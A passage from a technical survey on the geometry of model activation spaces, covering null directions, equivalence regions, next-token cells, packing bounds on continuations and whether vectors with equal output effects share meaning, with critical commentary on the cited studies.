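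For images, the researchers trained a four-layer vision transformer on handwritten digits. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and processes their vectors much as a language model processes token vectors. In one example, the model still classified a modified "8" as an 8 after 1,000 SiMEC steps, but as a 4 after 1,000 SiMExp steps.

These 1,000 steps took about 339 seconds per image on average. For BERT they took 7,089 seconds per sentence, or almost two hours. In 339 seconds, a method that randomly changes an image could produce up to 36,000 images, but on average only 19 of them had enough variation in brightness to pass a simple filter. All 1,000 SiMEC images passed. The filter rules out blank images, but passing it doesn't mean that SiMEC's images are recognisable or differ much from one another.

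Benfenati and colleagues also used the eigenvalues to rank the words in a sentence by importance. The average cosine similarity between their ranking scores and human annotations was 0.707, compared with 0.700 for an existing method. This advantage is very small given the standard deviation of about 0.3 for both methods.

### Vision transformers and different pictures with the same embedding

A direction is null only with respect to a particular map, and studies that use similar mathematics differentiate very different maps. Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, differentiated the map from an image's pixels to its embedding, a vector that later programs use in place of the image. Their main model, ImageBind's image encoder, turns 150,528 pixel values into 1,024 numbers, so the null space at any image has at least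 149,504 dimensions.

They measured how fast the embedding changed along 10,000 random null directions, and the rates were consistently small. Random directions in the whole pixel space had rates about a hundred times as high. Only 1,024 of the 150,528 dimensions lie outside the null space, so on average they contain 0.7% of a random direction's squared length. This small share accounts for nearly all of the change in the embedding.

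The researchers also changed one image, $x_0$, until its embedding matched that of another, $x_{tg}$, by using gradient descent to minimise

$$\tfrac12 \, \| f(x_0 + \Delta x) - f(x_{tg}) \|^2$$

Changes too small to see could move the embedding of a cat picture far from its original value and make it almost the same as that of a panda or a racing car. The directions found this way changed the embedding about 10,000 times as fast as null directions did. Other vision transformers, such as BEiT and Swin, gave similar results.

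This is strong evidence that an equivalence region can contain very different pictures, because any classifier that receives only the embedding has to treat them almost alike. But gradient descent found these pairs by changing the embedding, not by following null directions, so a match alone doesn't show that a path of constant output connects the two pictures. Salman and colleagues describe the regions as piecewise linear, but note that this is only approximately true because attention contains a softmax.

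### Maps inside language models

Two studies differentiate a language model's next-token distribution. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts from one activation in a middle layer, while *Prompt Geometry* (Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues, 2026) starts from the input vectors of all the tokens in a user's message.

In *Riemannian Geometry for Pre-trained Language Model Embeddings*, Konior, Quemy and colleagues (2026) trained a separate small network to compress BERT's activations after layer 9 from 768 numbers to 64. They calculated the Jacobian of that network, not of BERT, so their results don't show which changes BERT itself ignores. They use $JJ^\top$ instead of $J^\top J$, and acknowledge that calling it a pullback metric is an abuse of language. Their matrices helped to classify sentences. On a test of grammatical acceptability where guessing scores 0.5, they scored 0.782,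 compared with 0.731 for averaging the activations. However, an untrained network with random parameters already reached 0.760.

| Study | What varies | Output | Dimensions that must be null |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benfenati and colleagues | Vectors of chosen tokens or patches | Class scores | At least 765 for one BERT token and three classes |
| Salman and colleagues | Pixels | Image embedding | At least 149,504 |
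| Wang and colleagues | One activation | Next-token distribution | One in GPT-2, none in Llama or Qwen |
| Cavanagh and colleagues | All vectors of a message | Next-token distribution | At least 8,192 for nine tokens in Qwen3-0.6B |
| Konior and colleagues | One BERT activation | 64 numbers from a separate network | At least 704 |

The last column follows from counting coordinates. Three class scores give a Jacobian with only three rows, so nearly every direction is null. When the output covers a whole vocabulary, the earlier dimension count allows null directions other than GPT-2's uniform shift only if several vectors vary. A region that SiMEC traces for a hate-speech classifier therefore reveals little about the region where a language model's next-token distribution stays the same.

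### Near-zero eigenvalues

When the output is the whole vocabulary, an activation may have no exact null directions but many that come close. Wang and colleagues calculated the pullback metric exactly in GPT-2 Small and found that its eigenvalues spanned more than six orders of magnitude. The effective rank, roughly the number of directions that account for most of the metric, was between 2% and 17% of the 768 dimensions, depending on the layer. In the early and middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, it was below 0.2% of the 4,096 dimensions, or about 8 directions. The method for these larger models kept only 50 directions, which capped the effective rank at 50, but the results were far below that limit.

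Whether a small eigenvalue can count as zero depends on the step length. With the KL version of the metric, a step of length $s$ along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ produces a KL divergence of about $\tfrac12 \lambda s^2$. If $\lambda$ is 0.0001, a step of 10 gives a divergence of 0.005, but a step of 100 gives 0.5. Choosing a cutoff for "zero" therefore means choosing how much divergence to tolerate, and researchers should report both the cutoff and the step length.

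Rounding makes eigenvalues of exactly zero impossible to recognise anyway. $J^\top J$ can't have negative eigenvalues, but Benfenati and colleagues note that the computed values are sometimes negative. Konior and colleagues found values as low as $-2.2 \times 10^{-7}$ in 32-bit arithmetic, whose relative precision is about $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$, and switched to 64 bits to invert their matrices. Wang and colleagues report that the largest eigenvalue in GPT-2 is about $10^7$ times the smallest. The uniform shift should have an eigenvalue of exactly zero, which would make this ratio infinite, so the finite value may come from rounding.

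*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues that infinitely many steering vectors would be equivalent, because adding a null direction to a steering vector has no effect to first order. This requires directions whose first-order effect is exactly zero. The paper's evidence for them is that the Jacobian's effective rank is often low, but effective rank can be low when the effects are only close to zero. The paper estimates the size of the null space from how activations vary, which doesn't show how the output responds.

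In their experiments, adding random perpendicular directions to steering vectors in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B moved the scores for traits such as formality and politeness by an average of 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations. This result supports a large equivalence region for a coarse output with a generous tolerance, but doesn't establish exact equivalence.

### Drift along the path

Even an exact null direction is reliable only near the point where the experimenter calculated it. Cavanagh and colleagues measured how quickly the metric changes, using 200 messages to a fictional bank and 50 versions of each with one token replaced. They predicted how much each replacement would change the next-token distribution, then compared the predicted ranking with the actual ranking.

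| Basis of the prediction | Rank correlation, Qwen3-0.6B | Rank correlation, GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance between inputs | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Metric at the original message | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Metric added up along the line to the new message | 0.90 | 0.94 |

In Qwen, the metric at the starting point was no better than ordinary distance. For the message "someone stole my card can you shut it down", replacing "you" with the French "Vous" changed the distribution more than any other replacement, because the model then answered in French. The metric at the starting point ranked this replacement 26th out of 50, but the metric along the line ranked it second.

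This happens because sensitivity rises between two tokens. The output changed faster near the middle of the line than at the ends, by a factor of about 1.6 in Qwen and about four in GPT-2. This fits the earlier finding that Jacobians peak at the boundaries of stable regions. A direction that is null or nearly null at one token can therefore lead into a boundary.

SiMEC recalculates the metric at every step, which reduces its errors, but they can still accumulate. On the circle, every step along the tangent leads outwards, in either direction. After 1,000 steps of 0.05, $f$ has risen from 1 to 3.5. With the default step size, it reaches about 22 after 1,000 steps, even though the step shrinks as the circle grows.

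A correction after each step prevents most of this. At (1, 0.5), where $f$ is 1.25, the Jacobian is (2, 1). Dividing the error by the Jacobian's squared length gives 0.25/5 = 0.05, and moving back by 0.05 times the Jacobian leads to (0.9, 0.45). There $f$ is 1.0125, so one correction removes 95% of the error.

*Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar idea for image classifiers. Its algorithm moves in steps from a source image towards a target image, removing the part of each step that would change the classifier's loss for the source class. It then adds a small step that raises the model's confidence in that class, and stops if the confidence has fallen too far below its starting value. In one example, a picture of a goose gradually turned into a picture of a terrier while the model remained highly confident that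 it showed a goose.

The algorithm needs only one gradient per step because it preserves only one number, the confidence. If the confidence stays close to 1, the other classes share little probability, so the whole distribution is nearly constant too. At a confidence of 0.4, though, the other probabilities could change a great deal. SiMEC covers all output coordinates but doesn't correct its errors or check the output against a tolerance. Adding the correction and the check would be a simple improvement.

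### The cost of finding null directions

Finding all the eigenvectors of $g$ takes time proportional to $n^3$, where $n$ is the number of coordinates that can change. Ten token vectors in Qwen2-0.5B have 8,960 coordinates, so $g$ has about 80 million entries. Doubling the number of tokens makes the eigenvector calculation take about eight times as long, and SiMEC repeats it at every step.

For a classifier, finding a null direction doesn't require a large eigenvector calculation. A direction is null if it is perpendicular to every row of the Jacobian, and with three classes there are only three rows. The experimenter can pick a random vector and subtract its component in the space those rows span.

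The Jacobian for a next-token distribution has many more rows. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) notes that computing the full Jacobian from one token vector to the final vector takes one backward pass through the model per coordinate of the final vector. Wang and colleagues considered the full calculation infeasible for models with 8 billion parameters and approximated the metric with its 50 strongest directions. Directions perpendicular to these should have little effect, but they are not necessarily null.

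Cavanagh and colleagues calculate the Jacobian's product with one chosen direction at a time, without forming the full matrix. Their best predictions need six such calculations per replacement, while a single ordinary run of the model gives the exact answer. Patching therefore takes less computation and is more accurate for testing a known vector, so derivatives are useful mainly for finding new vectors to test.

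### Pieces that no path reaches

Even a perfect version of SiMEC would miss any part of an equivalence region that isn't connected to the starting point by a continuous path. *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes* (2022) looked for such parts in vision networks. It compared two searches for images that produce a given response in one unit of the network. A local search moved away from a starting image while keeping the response the same, and a global search could look anywhere. The global search found images much further away, and the paper concludes that sets of images with the same response are generally not connected. This conclusion assumes that the local search can reach every connected image, but the result would look the same if the search had got stuck.

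Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024), in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, found the opposite for images with similar predictions. Paths of low loss generally connected these images, and in trained networks the paths were nearly straight. Balasubramanian and colleagues also found that the model's confidence stayed high along the straight line from a source image to its disguised version.

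The results can both be right, because the studies compare different outputs and allow different amounts of change. For $f(x, y) = x^2$, the points with an output of exactly 1 form two separate lines, but a tolerance of 1 allows every output from 0 to 2 and joins the lines into one strip. If a language model's region has separate pieces, SiMEC would need a starting point in each to cover them all, and repeated searches like those of Kuratov and colleagues could provide these points.

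## Counting regions and the vectors inside them

Following null directions explores one region at a time, so it can't show how many regions there are. The number depends most on which output the experimenter compares. At the final layer of Qwen2-0.5B, there are at most 151,936 regions if only the most probable next token matters. If the ranking of all tokens by probability matters, there can be more regions than vectors the model can store.

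### Next-token cells

Each row of Qwen2-0.5B's output matrix has at most one next-token cell, which gives the maximum of 151,936. At a final-layer vector $x$, token $t$ beats token $s$ if

$$(w_t - w_s) \cdot (g \odot x) > 0$$

where $w_t$ and $w_s$ are the tokens' rows and $g$ holds the multipliers of the last normalisation. Normalisation also divides $x$ by a positive number, but this can't change the sign. Each comparison therefore splits the space along a flat boundary through the origin, and the cell of $t$ is the part where it wins all 151,935 comparisons.

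Such a cell is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its vectors stays inside it. If the expression above gives "quiet" a lead of 3 over "dark" at one vector and 1 at another, the lead at the midpoint is 2. The same holds for every other rival. This applies to the stream before the last normalisation. Normalised vectors lie on a curved surface, and a straight line between two of them leaves that surface. In GPT-2, the last normalisation also adds a learned vector, which can bend the boundaries, so its cells may not be convex even before normalisation.

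Inserting the vector at an earlier layer doesn't add any classes, because the possible answers are the same. But a class can then have curved boundaries and consist of separate pieces, and the size of the vocabulary doesn't limit the number of pieces.

Some tokens may have no cell at all. Suppose that three tokens have the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and a fourth has (0.2, 0.2). The fourth row is a weighted average of the others:

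$$(0.2,\, 0.2) = 0.4\,(1, 0) + 0.4\,(0, 1) + 0.2\,(-1, -1)$$

The fourth token's logit is therefore always the same weighted average of the other three logits, so it can't exceed the largest of them. *Stolen Probability* (2020) proves this limit for any token whose row lies inside the convex hull of the other tokens' rows, the smallest convex shape that contains them.

A bias term, a fixed number added to each token's logit, can give such a token a cell. If the fourth token has a bias of 1 and the others have none, it wins at the origin, where its logit is 1 and the others are 0. Far from the origin, one of the other tokens always wins, so this cell is bounded. The cell matters in practice only if the model produces vectors close enough to the origin to fall inside it.

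In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) combined two searches to find tokens without a cell. The fast search starts at the token's row and, whenever another token scores highest there, reflects the point across the boundary between the two tokens. If this fails after 2,500 steps, a slower search looks for the largest ball that fits inside the cell. If no ball fits, the token has no cell.

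They found no such tokens in seven language models, including GPT-2 and BERT, and the fast search needed fewer than 1.2 steps per token on average. Of 143 translation models, 13 had some, all from one group with 512 dimensions and a bias term. Most of the affected tokens were rare fragments such as single characters. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports that the same code found none in two more language models.

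In high dimensions, a row is unlikely to lie inside the hull of the others. With 10,000 random rows, Grivas and colleagues expect every token to have a cell above about 30 dimensions. These tests cover only older models, but current models have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A token with a cell may still never be the top prediction, because there may be no prompt that produces a vector in that cell.

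### How unequal the cells are

Next-token cells extend outwards without limit, so comparing their volumes requires a cutoff. Meyer and colleagues drew a box around the final-layer vectors of random prompts, with a separate range for each coordinate. They sampled 50 million points evenly from the box and recorded the most probable next token at each point.

| Model | Share of the largest cell | Share of the five largest |
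|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 81% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 70% | 94% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38% | 77% |
| Pythia-1B | 25% | 65% |
| Pythia-410M | 21% | 47% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.55% | 2.1% |
| Gemma-3-270M | 0.011% | 0.044% |

If all cells were equal, each token in Qwen2.5-0.5B would have about 0.0007% of the box. The largest cell has about 100,000 times that share, while Gemma's largest cell has about 30 times an equal share. In most models, the largest cells belong to very common tokens such as line breaks, punctuation and function words. Meyer and colleagues suggest that Gemma and the smallest Pythia model have too many rare tokens for their size, so training may have left many rows close to random.

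These shares describe the box rather than the model's behaviour on text, where Qwen2.5-0.5B doesn't predict the same token 70% of the time. If a few coordinates vary much more widely than the rest, they dominate the logits at random points and favour the same few tokens, even if real activations rarely combine such values. The method also can't measure the smallest cells, because one hit among 50 million points is already a share of $2 \times 10^{-8}$.

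### Counting the orders of all tokens

A finer output divides the same space into many more cells. Suppose that two vectors count as the same only if they put the whole vocabulary in the same order of probability. Four tokens have 24 possible orders, but if the vectors have two coordinates and there is no bias, only 12 can occur. As Grivas and colleagues explain, this number depends only on the number of tokens $V$ and the number of dimensions $d$, provided that the rows are in general position. It follows the recurrence

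$$N(V, d) = N(V-1,\, d) + (V-1)\, N(V-1,\, d-1)$$

with $N(2, d) = N(V, 1) = 2$. Ten tokens in two dimensions have 90 possible orders out of 3,628,800.

For the 151,936 rows and 896 dimensions of Qwen2-0.5B, the recurrence gives about $10^{6749}$ cells. An 896-dimensional vector of 16-bit numbers has only about $10^{4315}$ possible values, so almost all cells contain no vector that the model can store. By contrast, if only the top token matters, the average cell contains about $10^{4310}$ storable vectors.

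### The packing bound on continuations

For longer continuations, the number of conceivable outputs grows quickly, because a vocabulary of $V$ tokens allows $V^n$ texts of $n$ tokens. Meyer and colleagues calculated how many of these a model could produce from $m$ freely chosen input vectors if it always picks the most probable token. Their argument has five steps:

1. The $m$ vectors have $dm$ coordinates in total, each between $-r$ and $r$.
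2. The model has a limited precision $\varepsilon$ and can't distinguish inputs that are too close together. The number of inputs it can distinguish is therefore at most the packing number, the largest number of inputs that are all more than $\varepsilon$ apart in at least one coordinate.
3. Draw a cube with sides of length $\varepsilon$ around each of these inputs. The cubes don't overlap, and together they fit inside a larger cube with sides of length $2r + \varepsilon$. Dividing the volumes shows that there are at most

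$$\left(\frac{2r + \varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\right)^{dm} = \left(1 + \frac{2r}{\varepsilon}\right)^{dm}$$

4. Always picking the most probable token leaves nothing to chance, so each distinguishable input leads to exactly one continuation. The bound on inputs is therefore also a bound on continuations.
5. Once $V^n$ exceeds this bound, some texts of $n$ tokens are out of reach. This happens when

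$$n > m\, d\, \frac{\ln(1 + 2r/\varepsilon)}{\ln V}$$

For one vector with $d = 768$, $r/\varepsilon = 1{,}000$ and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the limit is

$$768 \times \frac{\ln 2{,}001}{\ln 50{,}257} = 768 \times \frac{7.601}{10.825} \approx 539$$

At best, a single input vector can therefore select any text of up to 539 tokens. At most about 1 in 1,900 texts of 540 tokens is reachable, and at most 1 in 98 million texts of 541 tokens. The limit depends only weakly on precision, because $r/\varepsilon$ is inside a logarithm. Making this ratio ten times as large raises the limit from 539 to 703 tokens.

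The bound limits the maximum number of equivalence classes when the output is the greedy continuation of $n$ tokens. It gives no minimum, since a model that answered every input with the same word would also satisfy it. It doesn't limit how many pieces a class has, or apply to the regions that arise when the experimenter compares probabilities within a tolerance.

Prompts made of real tokens can reach only a tiny fraction of the continuations the bound allows. The vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so a one-token prompt can lead to at most 50,257 different continuations, however long they are. Nearly all the others would require vectors that don't correspond to any token.

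We can also use the bound to estimate how many vectors produce the same output. In the example, one input vector can take about $10^{2535}$ distinguishable values, and there are about $10^{301}$ texts of 64 tokens. If every text were reachable, an average of about $10^{2234}$ distinguishable vectors would produce each one. This fits the earlier observation that separate searches for the same passage end at many different vectors.

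### Testing the bound by cramming

Meyer and colleagues tested the bound using Kuratov and colleagues' method of training input vectors to make a frozen model reproduce a text. They trained one to five vectors for 3,000 steps, with 20 target texts for each combination of text length and number of vectors. The targets were book passages and strings of random tokens. A trial succeeded only if the model generated the exact text.

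For a given number of vectors, nearly all trials succeeded up to a certain length, beyond which the success rate fell sharply. The length at which half the trials succeeded grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a straight line fitted this growth with an $R^2$ of 0.999 for book passages and 0.995 for random strings. As in Kuratov and colleagues' experiments, the same number of vectors could hold longer natural passages than random strings.

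The next table gives tokens per input vector for book passages. The bounds follow from the constants in the paper, and the measured values are those bounds divided by the reported ratios.

| Model | Simple bound | Measured | Simple bound ÷ measured | Refined bound ÷ measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 840 | 90 | 9.2 | 6.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,100 | 110 | 9.8 | 6.0 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,230 | 290 | 7.8 | 4.6 |
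| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1,000 | 70 | 14.1 | 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,630 | 80 | 20.4 | 10.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1,970 | 140 | 14.3 | 10.7 |
| Gemma-3-270M | 510 | 45 | 11.5 | 8.8 |

The simple bound is about 8 to 20 times the measured value. The refined bound uses a separate range for each coordinate and accounts for the unequal cells, which reduces the factor to about 5 to 11. The paper's abstract gives a factor below 10, but two of the seven models are slightly above that even with the refined bound.

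The refined figure is an estimate, not a proven upper bound. It calculates a text's volume share by multiplying its tokens' cell shares, which assumes that each cell's size is independent of the preceding text. Both versions also take $r$ from final-layer vectors, although the trained vectors enter at the input. This mismatch has a limited effect because $r$ appears inside a logarithm. For Pythia-160M, a tenfold error in $r$ would change the simple bound by about 160 tokens.

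Part of the gap may come from searches that failed to find a solution. In Llama-3.2-1B, Kuratov and colleagues stored 7,168 tokens in 16 vectors. That is 448 per vector, more than three times the value in the table. They trained for longer and accepted texts with up to 1% of the tokens wrong, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, the measured value depends on the search as well as the model. The linear growth is also weak support for the packing argument, because any scheme that stores a fixed amount of text in each vector would produce it.

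Meyer and colleagues prove a second bound, which applies to prompts of any length. It assumes that a model can't distinguish two prompts if the vectors in them are distributed in nearly the same way. The bound is finite, but for the numbers in the example it has more than $10^{2535}$ digits. The researchers link the bound to an experiment in which models trained to copy strings of up to 50 tokens failed abruptly on longer ones. The bound can't explain this, because it rules nothing out at such lengths. The models may not have learned to copy strings longer than those they trained on.

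### Why a wide angle can mean a tiny region

Grouping vectors by continuation or top token gives classes with exact borders, but stable regions depend on a tolerance and are much harder to count. Their angular width can be a misleading guide to their size. In the GPT-2 Small experiment described earlier, the output barely changed until a random rotation reached about 40°. If the region were a cap containing all directions within 40° of the activation, it would seem large, because such a cap covers 12% of the surface of an ordinary sphere.

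In $d$ dimensions, a cap with an angle $\theta$ well below 90° covers a share of approximately

$$\frac{\sin^{d-1}\theta}{\cos\theta\,\sqrt{2\pi d}}$$

For 40° and 768 dimensions, the sine is 0.643, and its 767th power is about $6 \times 10^{-148}$. The denominator is about 53, so the cap covers about $10^{-149}$ of the sphere. This fraction is very sensitive to small errors in the angle. A 45° cap would cover about $10^{-117}$ of the sphere, which is $10^{32}$ times as much.

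Covering the sphere would therefore take at least $10^{149}$ caps of 40°. Real activations occupy only a small part of the sphere, so this isn't an estimate of the number of stable regions. At the same point in GPT-2 Small, activations have a typical length of 56, and those from different passages are 40 apart on average, which corresponds to an angle of 42°. A 40° cap around one activation could therefore contain a large share of the activations from other passages, although it covers almost none of the sphere.

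Those passages don't all lead to the same output, so the stable region must be narrower toward many other activations than in random directions, which means it can't be a cap. An angle measured in random directions gives neither the region's share of the sphere nor its share of real activations, which are two different measures of its size.

Janiak and colleagues suggested directly estimating the size or number of stable regions as a next step. No later study appears to have done this for a language model. The closest is Watkins's sampling of GPT-J, in which 63% of random vectors at the distance of real tokens produced definitions about group membership. That figure covers one very broad type of output, for one kind of prompt.

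### Estimating volume with random rays

A natural way to measure a region directly is to draw rays from its centre in random directions and find out how far each one goes before the output changes too much. If $R(u)$ is the distance in direction $u$ and $B_n$ is the volume of a ball with radius 1 in $n$ dimensions, the volume is

$$\text{volume} = B_n \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[R(u)^n\big]$$

This method counts only the part of the region that a straight line from the centre can reach without leaving the region. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) analyses the method for a model's parameters instead of its activations. The region in that paper contains all parameter settings that keep the average KL divergence from the trained model below a threshold, usually 0.01.

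The method fails because of the exponent. In 768 dimensions, a ray that is 10% longer than another contributes $1.1^{768}$, or about $10^{32}$, times as much to the average. If one ray in a billion were 10% longer than the rest, these rare rays would account for almost all the volume, but a sample of 1,000 rays would almost certainly miss them. The estimate is correct on average over all possible samples, but nearly every sample gives a result far too small. Scherlis and Belrose work with up to 31 million parameters, where the shortfall can be millions of orders of magnitude.

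An ellipsoid shows the problem even without rare rays. Let half of its 768 axes have a radius of 1 and the other half a radius of 10. A random direction has about equal components along both kinds of axis, so nearly every ray has a length of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.01}} \approx 1.41$$

But the ellipsoid has the same volume as a ball of radius $\sqrt{1 \times 10} \approx 3.16$. An estimate from typical rays is too small by a factor of about $10^{270}$. The rays all have similar lengths, so the experimenter could not detect the error from the sample.

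Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by sampling flat directions more often, where the output changes slowly and rays tend to be longer. They then correct for the uneven sampling. For an ellipsoid, the ideal choice of sampling would make every ray give the exact volume. On Pythia-31M, the method raised the estimate substantially, which is an improvement because large overestimates are very unlikely. They say they don't know how close the result is to the true volume.

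The same approach could work for activations, which have far fewer dimensions than parameters. The pullback metric from the previous section already shows which directions are flat near the starting point, but the flattest ones may not be those in which the region extends furthest. In a network with 4,810 parameters, using the corresponding full matrix for parameters hardly improved the estimate, while using only its diagonal worked much better.

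Another obstacle is that a region's volume can be infinite. Scherlis and Belrose found directions in which changing the parameters had no effect, so they replaced ordinary volume with probability under a Gaussian distribution. Regions of activations need a similar fix, because the output stops changing much far enough along any ray. An experimenter could restrict the vectors to a sphere or weight them by how likely they are in real text, but each choice gives a different size.

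### Regions fitted to activations

Some studies divide activation space into regions without comparing outputs. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes fitting mixtures of Gaussian clouds to 100 million activations from each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Some clouds covered a specific set of tokens or contexts, while others covered a broad theme. Gemma's clouds were more often tied to particular tokens, and Llama's to themes.

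The researchers choose the number of clouds before fitting them, so that number doesn't measure how many equivalence regions there are. Choosing a larger number produced a higher proportion of narrow clouds.

### The latent semantic manifold proposal

Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, proposes a way to give each token a size. The hypothesis is that a layer's activations lie on a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. At the final layer, each token's region is the part of this surface inside its next-token cell. Its size, which Mabrok calls semantic volume, is

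$$\mu(R_t) = \int_{R_t} \sqrt{\det g(z)}\; dz$$

where $z$ stands for coordinates on the surface and $g$ is the Fisher information matrix in those coordinates. The paper interprets this volume as the breadth of the token's concept, but its experiments don't measure it for any token.

The experiments instead measure the margin, the gap between the two highest logits. They use about 1,800 activations per layer in each of six models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia series, all released in 2023 or earlier and with at most 1.5 billion parameters. Between 40% and 51% of positions had a margin below 0.5, so the top token was less than 1.65 times as probable as the runner-up. The share of positions below a small threshold grew roughly in proportion to the threshold, as a theorem in the paper predicts.

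This agreement is weak evidence that the activations lie on a smooth manifold, because almost any continuous quantity that can come arbitrarily close to zero shows the same proportional growth. The experiments also count positions in a text, while the theorem is about volume on the manifold.

Another theorem gives a lower bound on the average error from replacing a point on the surface with its nearest token. The bound falls slowly as the vocabulary grows. On a surface with 20 dimensions, halving it takes 1,024 times as many tokens. The bound can't be calculated for any model because it depends on the surface's total volume, which nobody has measured. In addition, choosing the nearest token matches the model's own rule only if all token vectors have the same length.

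Semantic volume itself has a drawback as a measure of region size. Mabrok notes that the Fisher matrix shrinks towards zero where the model is very confident. With only two tokens, the output depends on a single number, the difference $u$ between their logits. The cell where "quiet" wins contains every positive $u$ and is infinitely long. Its length under the Fisher metric is

$$\int_0^\infty \sqrt{p(1-p)}\; du = \frac{\pi}{2} \approx 1.57, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

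and more than 99% of this length lies below $u = 10$. The infinitely many vectors beyond that point add almost nothing, because they all give nearly the same distribution.

Fisher volume measures how many different outputs a region contains, not how many vectors. It could still help count regions within a tolerance. In the two-token case, a KL divergence of 0.02 corresponds to a Fisher distance of about 0.2. The whole line of two-token distributions has length $\pi$, so about 16 distributions fit on it at that spacing.

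The count for a real model depends on how many independent directions its output has. Mabrok's estimates for the final layer range from 11 to 17 dimensions across the six models. With 11 directions like this one, there would be $16^{11}$, or about $10^{13}$, distinguishable outputs, and with 17 there would be about $10^{20}$. These totals are only illustrations, because the estimates come from the kind of estimator that Schulte and Rügamer criticised.

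## Whether vectors with the same effect have the same meaning

The regions in the previous sections group vectors by their effect on a model's output. It is tempting to conclude that all the vectors in a region mean the same thing. The full argument would be:

1. Vectors A and B produce the same output in the tests that someone has run.
2. They would also produce the same output in every other test.
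3. A vector's meaning for the model is nothing more than its effect on the output.
4. Therefore, A and B have the same meaning for the model.

Experiments can support line 1 directly. Line 2 generalises from a limited sample, and line 3 is a claim about what meaning is, which experiments alone can't settle. The words "for the model" are necessary because most vectors match no token and so have no dictionary meaning to compare.

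If the test covers only the next token, it is easy to find counterexamples to line 2. The 10,000 prompts about the quick brown fox all led to "dog", but the Wikipedia passages in them didn't all mean the same thing. Liu, Trager and colleagues (2023) give a more ordinary example in *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models*. The word "The" is often the most likely next token, whatever the text before it is about.

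Paraphrases are a problem for line 3, which implies that a difference in effect is a difference in meaning. "The dog ate the bone" means the same with or without a full stop, but after the full stop the next word probably starts with a capital letter. Replacing "you" with "Vous" in the message to a bank hardly changed its meaning, but it made the model answer in French. Anyone who accepts line 3 must either say that these pairs differ in meaning or compare outputs in a way that ignores wording and language.

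A single vector can also produce different outputs in different contexts, as the token vector for "it" does. A vector's effect therefore has to be a rule that gives an output for every context.

### Meaning as a distribution over continuations

Liu and colleagues propose that the meaning of a text for a model is the model's distribution over everything that could come next. They score a continuation $t$ with tokens $a_1, \ldots, a_m$ after a text $s$ as

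$$M_s(t) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} P(a_i \mid s, a_1, \ldots, a_{i-1})^{1/m}$$

This is the geometric mean of the tokens' probabilities. Two texts $u$ and $v$ have the same meaning if $M_u(t) = M_v(t)$ for every possible continuation. Otherwise, their distance is the average of

$$|\ln M_u(t) - \ln M_v(t)|$$

over continuations that the model generates, half of them from $u$ and half from $v$. For example, if the two tokens of a continuation have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 after $u$, and 0.1 and 0.4 after $v$, the scores are 0.447 and 0.2, and the difference in logarithms is 0.80.

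The proposal has precedents in Wittgenstein's view that meaning is use and in automata theory, where two beginnings of a text are equivalent if the same continuations are allowed after both. A stricter relation compares two pieces of text and requires this to hold whatever text comes before them. It suits a vector inserted in the middle of a text and corresponds to agreement in every context, the last of the five outputs in the section on definitions.

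To test the proposal, Liu and colleagues compared their distances with human ratings of how similar two sentences are. They generated 20 continuations of up to 20 tokens from each sentence. For the 2023 model Falcon-7B, the average rank correlation over seven datasets was 0.657, compared with 0.224 when they used only the next-token distributions. The correlation was mostly higher for larger models, rising from 0.493 for GPT-2 to 0.666 for LLaMA-33B.

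These results are good evidence that longer continuations carry more of a text's content than the next token does. They are weaker evidence for the definition, because distances can rank sentence pairs well even if a distance of zero doesn't guarantee the same meaning. The correlations also depend on what follows each sentence. The researchers added a full stop wherever one was missing, and without this step the correlation for Falcon-7B fell to 0.601. Adding the words "This sentence implies" after each sentence raised the correlation for LLaMA-13B from 0.653 to 0.778. Continuations reflect punctuation and style as well as content, and a prompt that asks about content reduces the influence of punctuation and style.

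The same effect occurs with pictures. LLaVA, a model that accepts images, tends to describe a picture but to continue a caption as if it were the start of a text. A picture and its caption therefore differ in meaning under the definition. When the researchers added a request to describe the image to the end of each, the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.571 to 0.676.

The measurement can also miss differences because it samples continuations, whereas the definition covers all of them. Suppose a user asks for the capital of France in one prompt and the host city of the 1924 Summer Olympics in another, and requests a one-word answer to both. A good model answers "Paris" to both and stops, so the measured distance is close to zero. A follow-up such as "How do you know?" would lead to different answers, but the model would hardly ever generate that question, so the sample almost certainly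 misses it. Averaging over tokens can also hide a decisive word. If one token in a 20-token continuation is ten times as likely after $u$ as after $v$, and the rest are equally likely, the average difference in log-probability is only $\ln(10)/20 \approx 0.12$.

Some researchers reject line 3 altogether. Liu and colleagues discuss a 2020 argument by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller that a model trained only on text can't learn meaning, because meaning connects expressions to a speaker's intentions, which lie outside language. If this is right, equal continuations show that a model treats two vectors alike, but not that they mean the same. Liu and colleagues avoid much of this debate by speaking of meaning from the model's perspective. This makes line 3 true by definition, so the argument depends on line 2.

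### Comparing answers by meaning instead of wording

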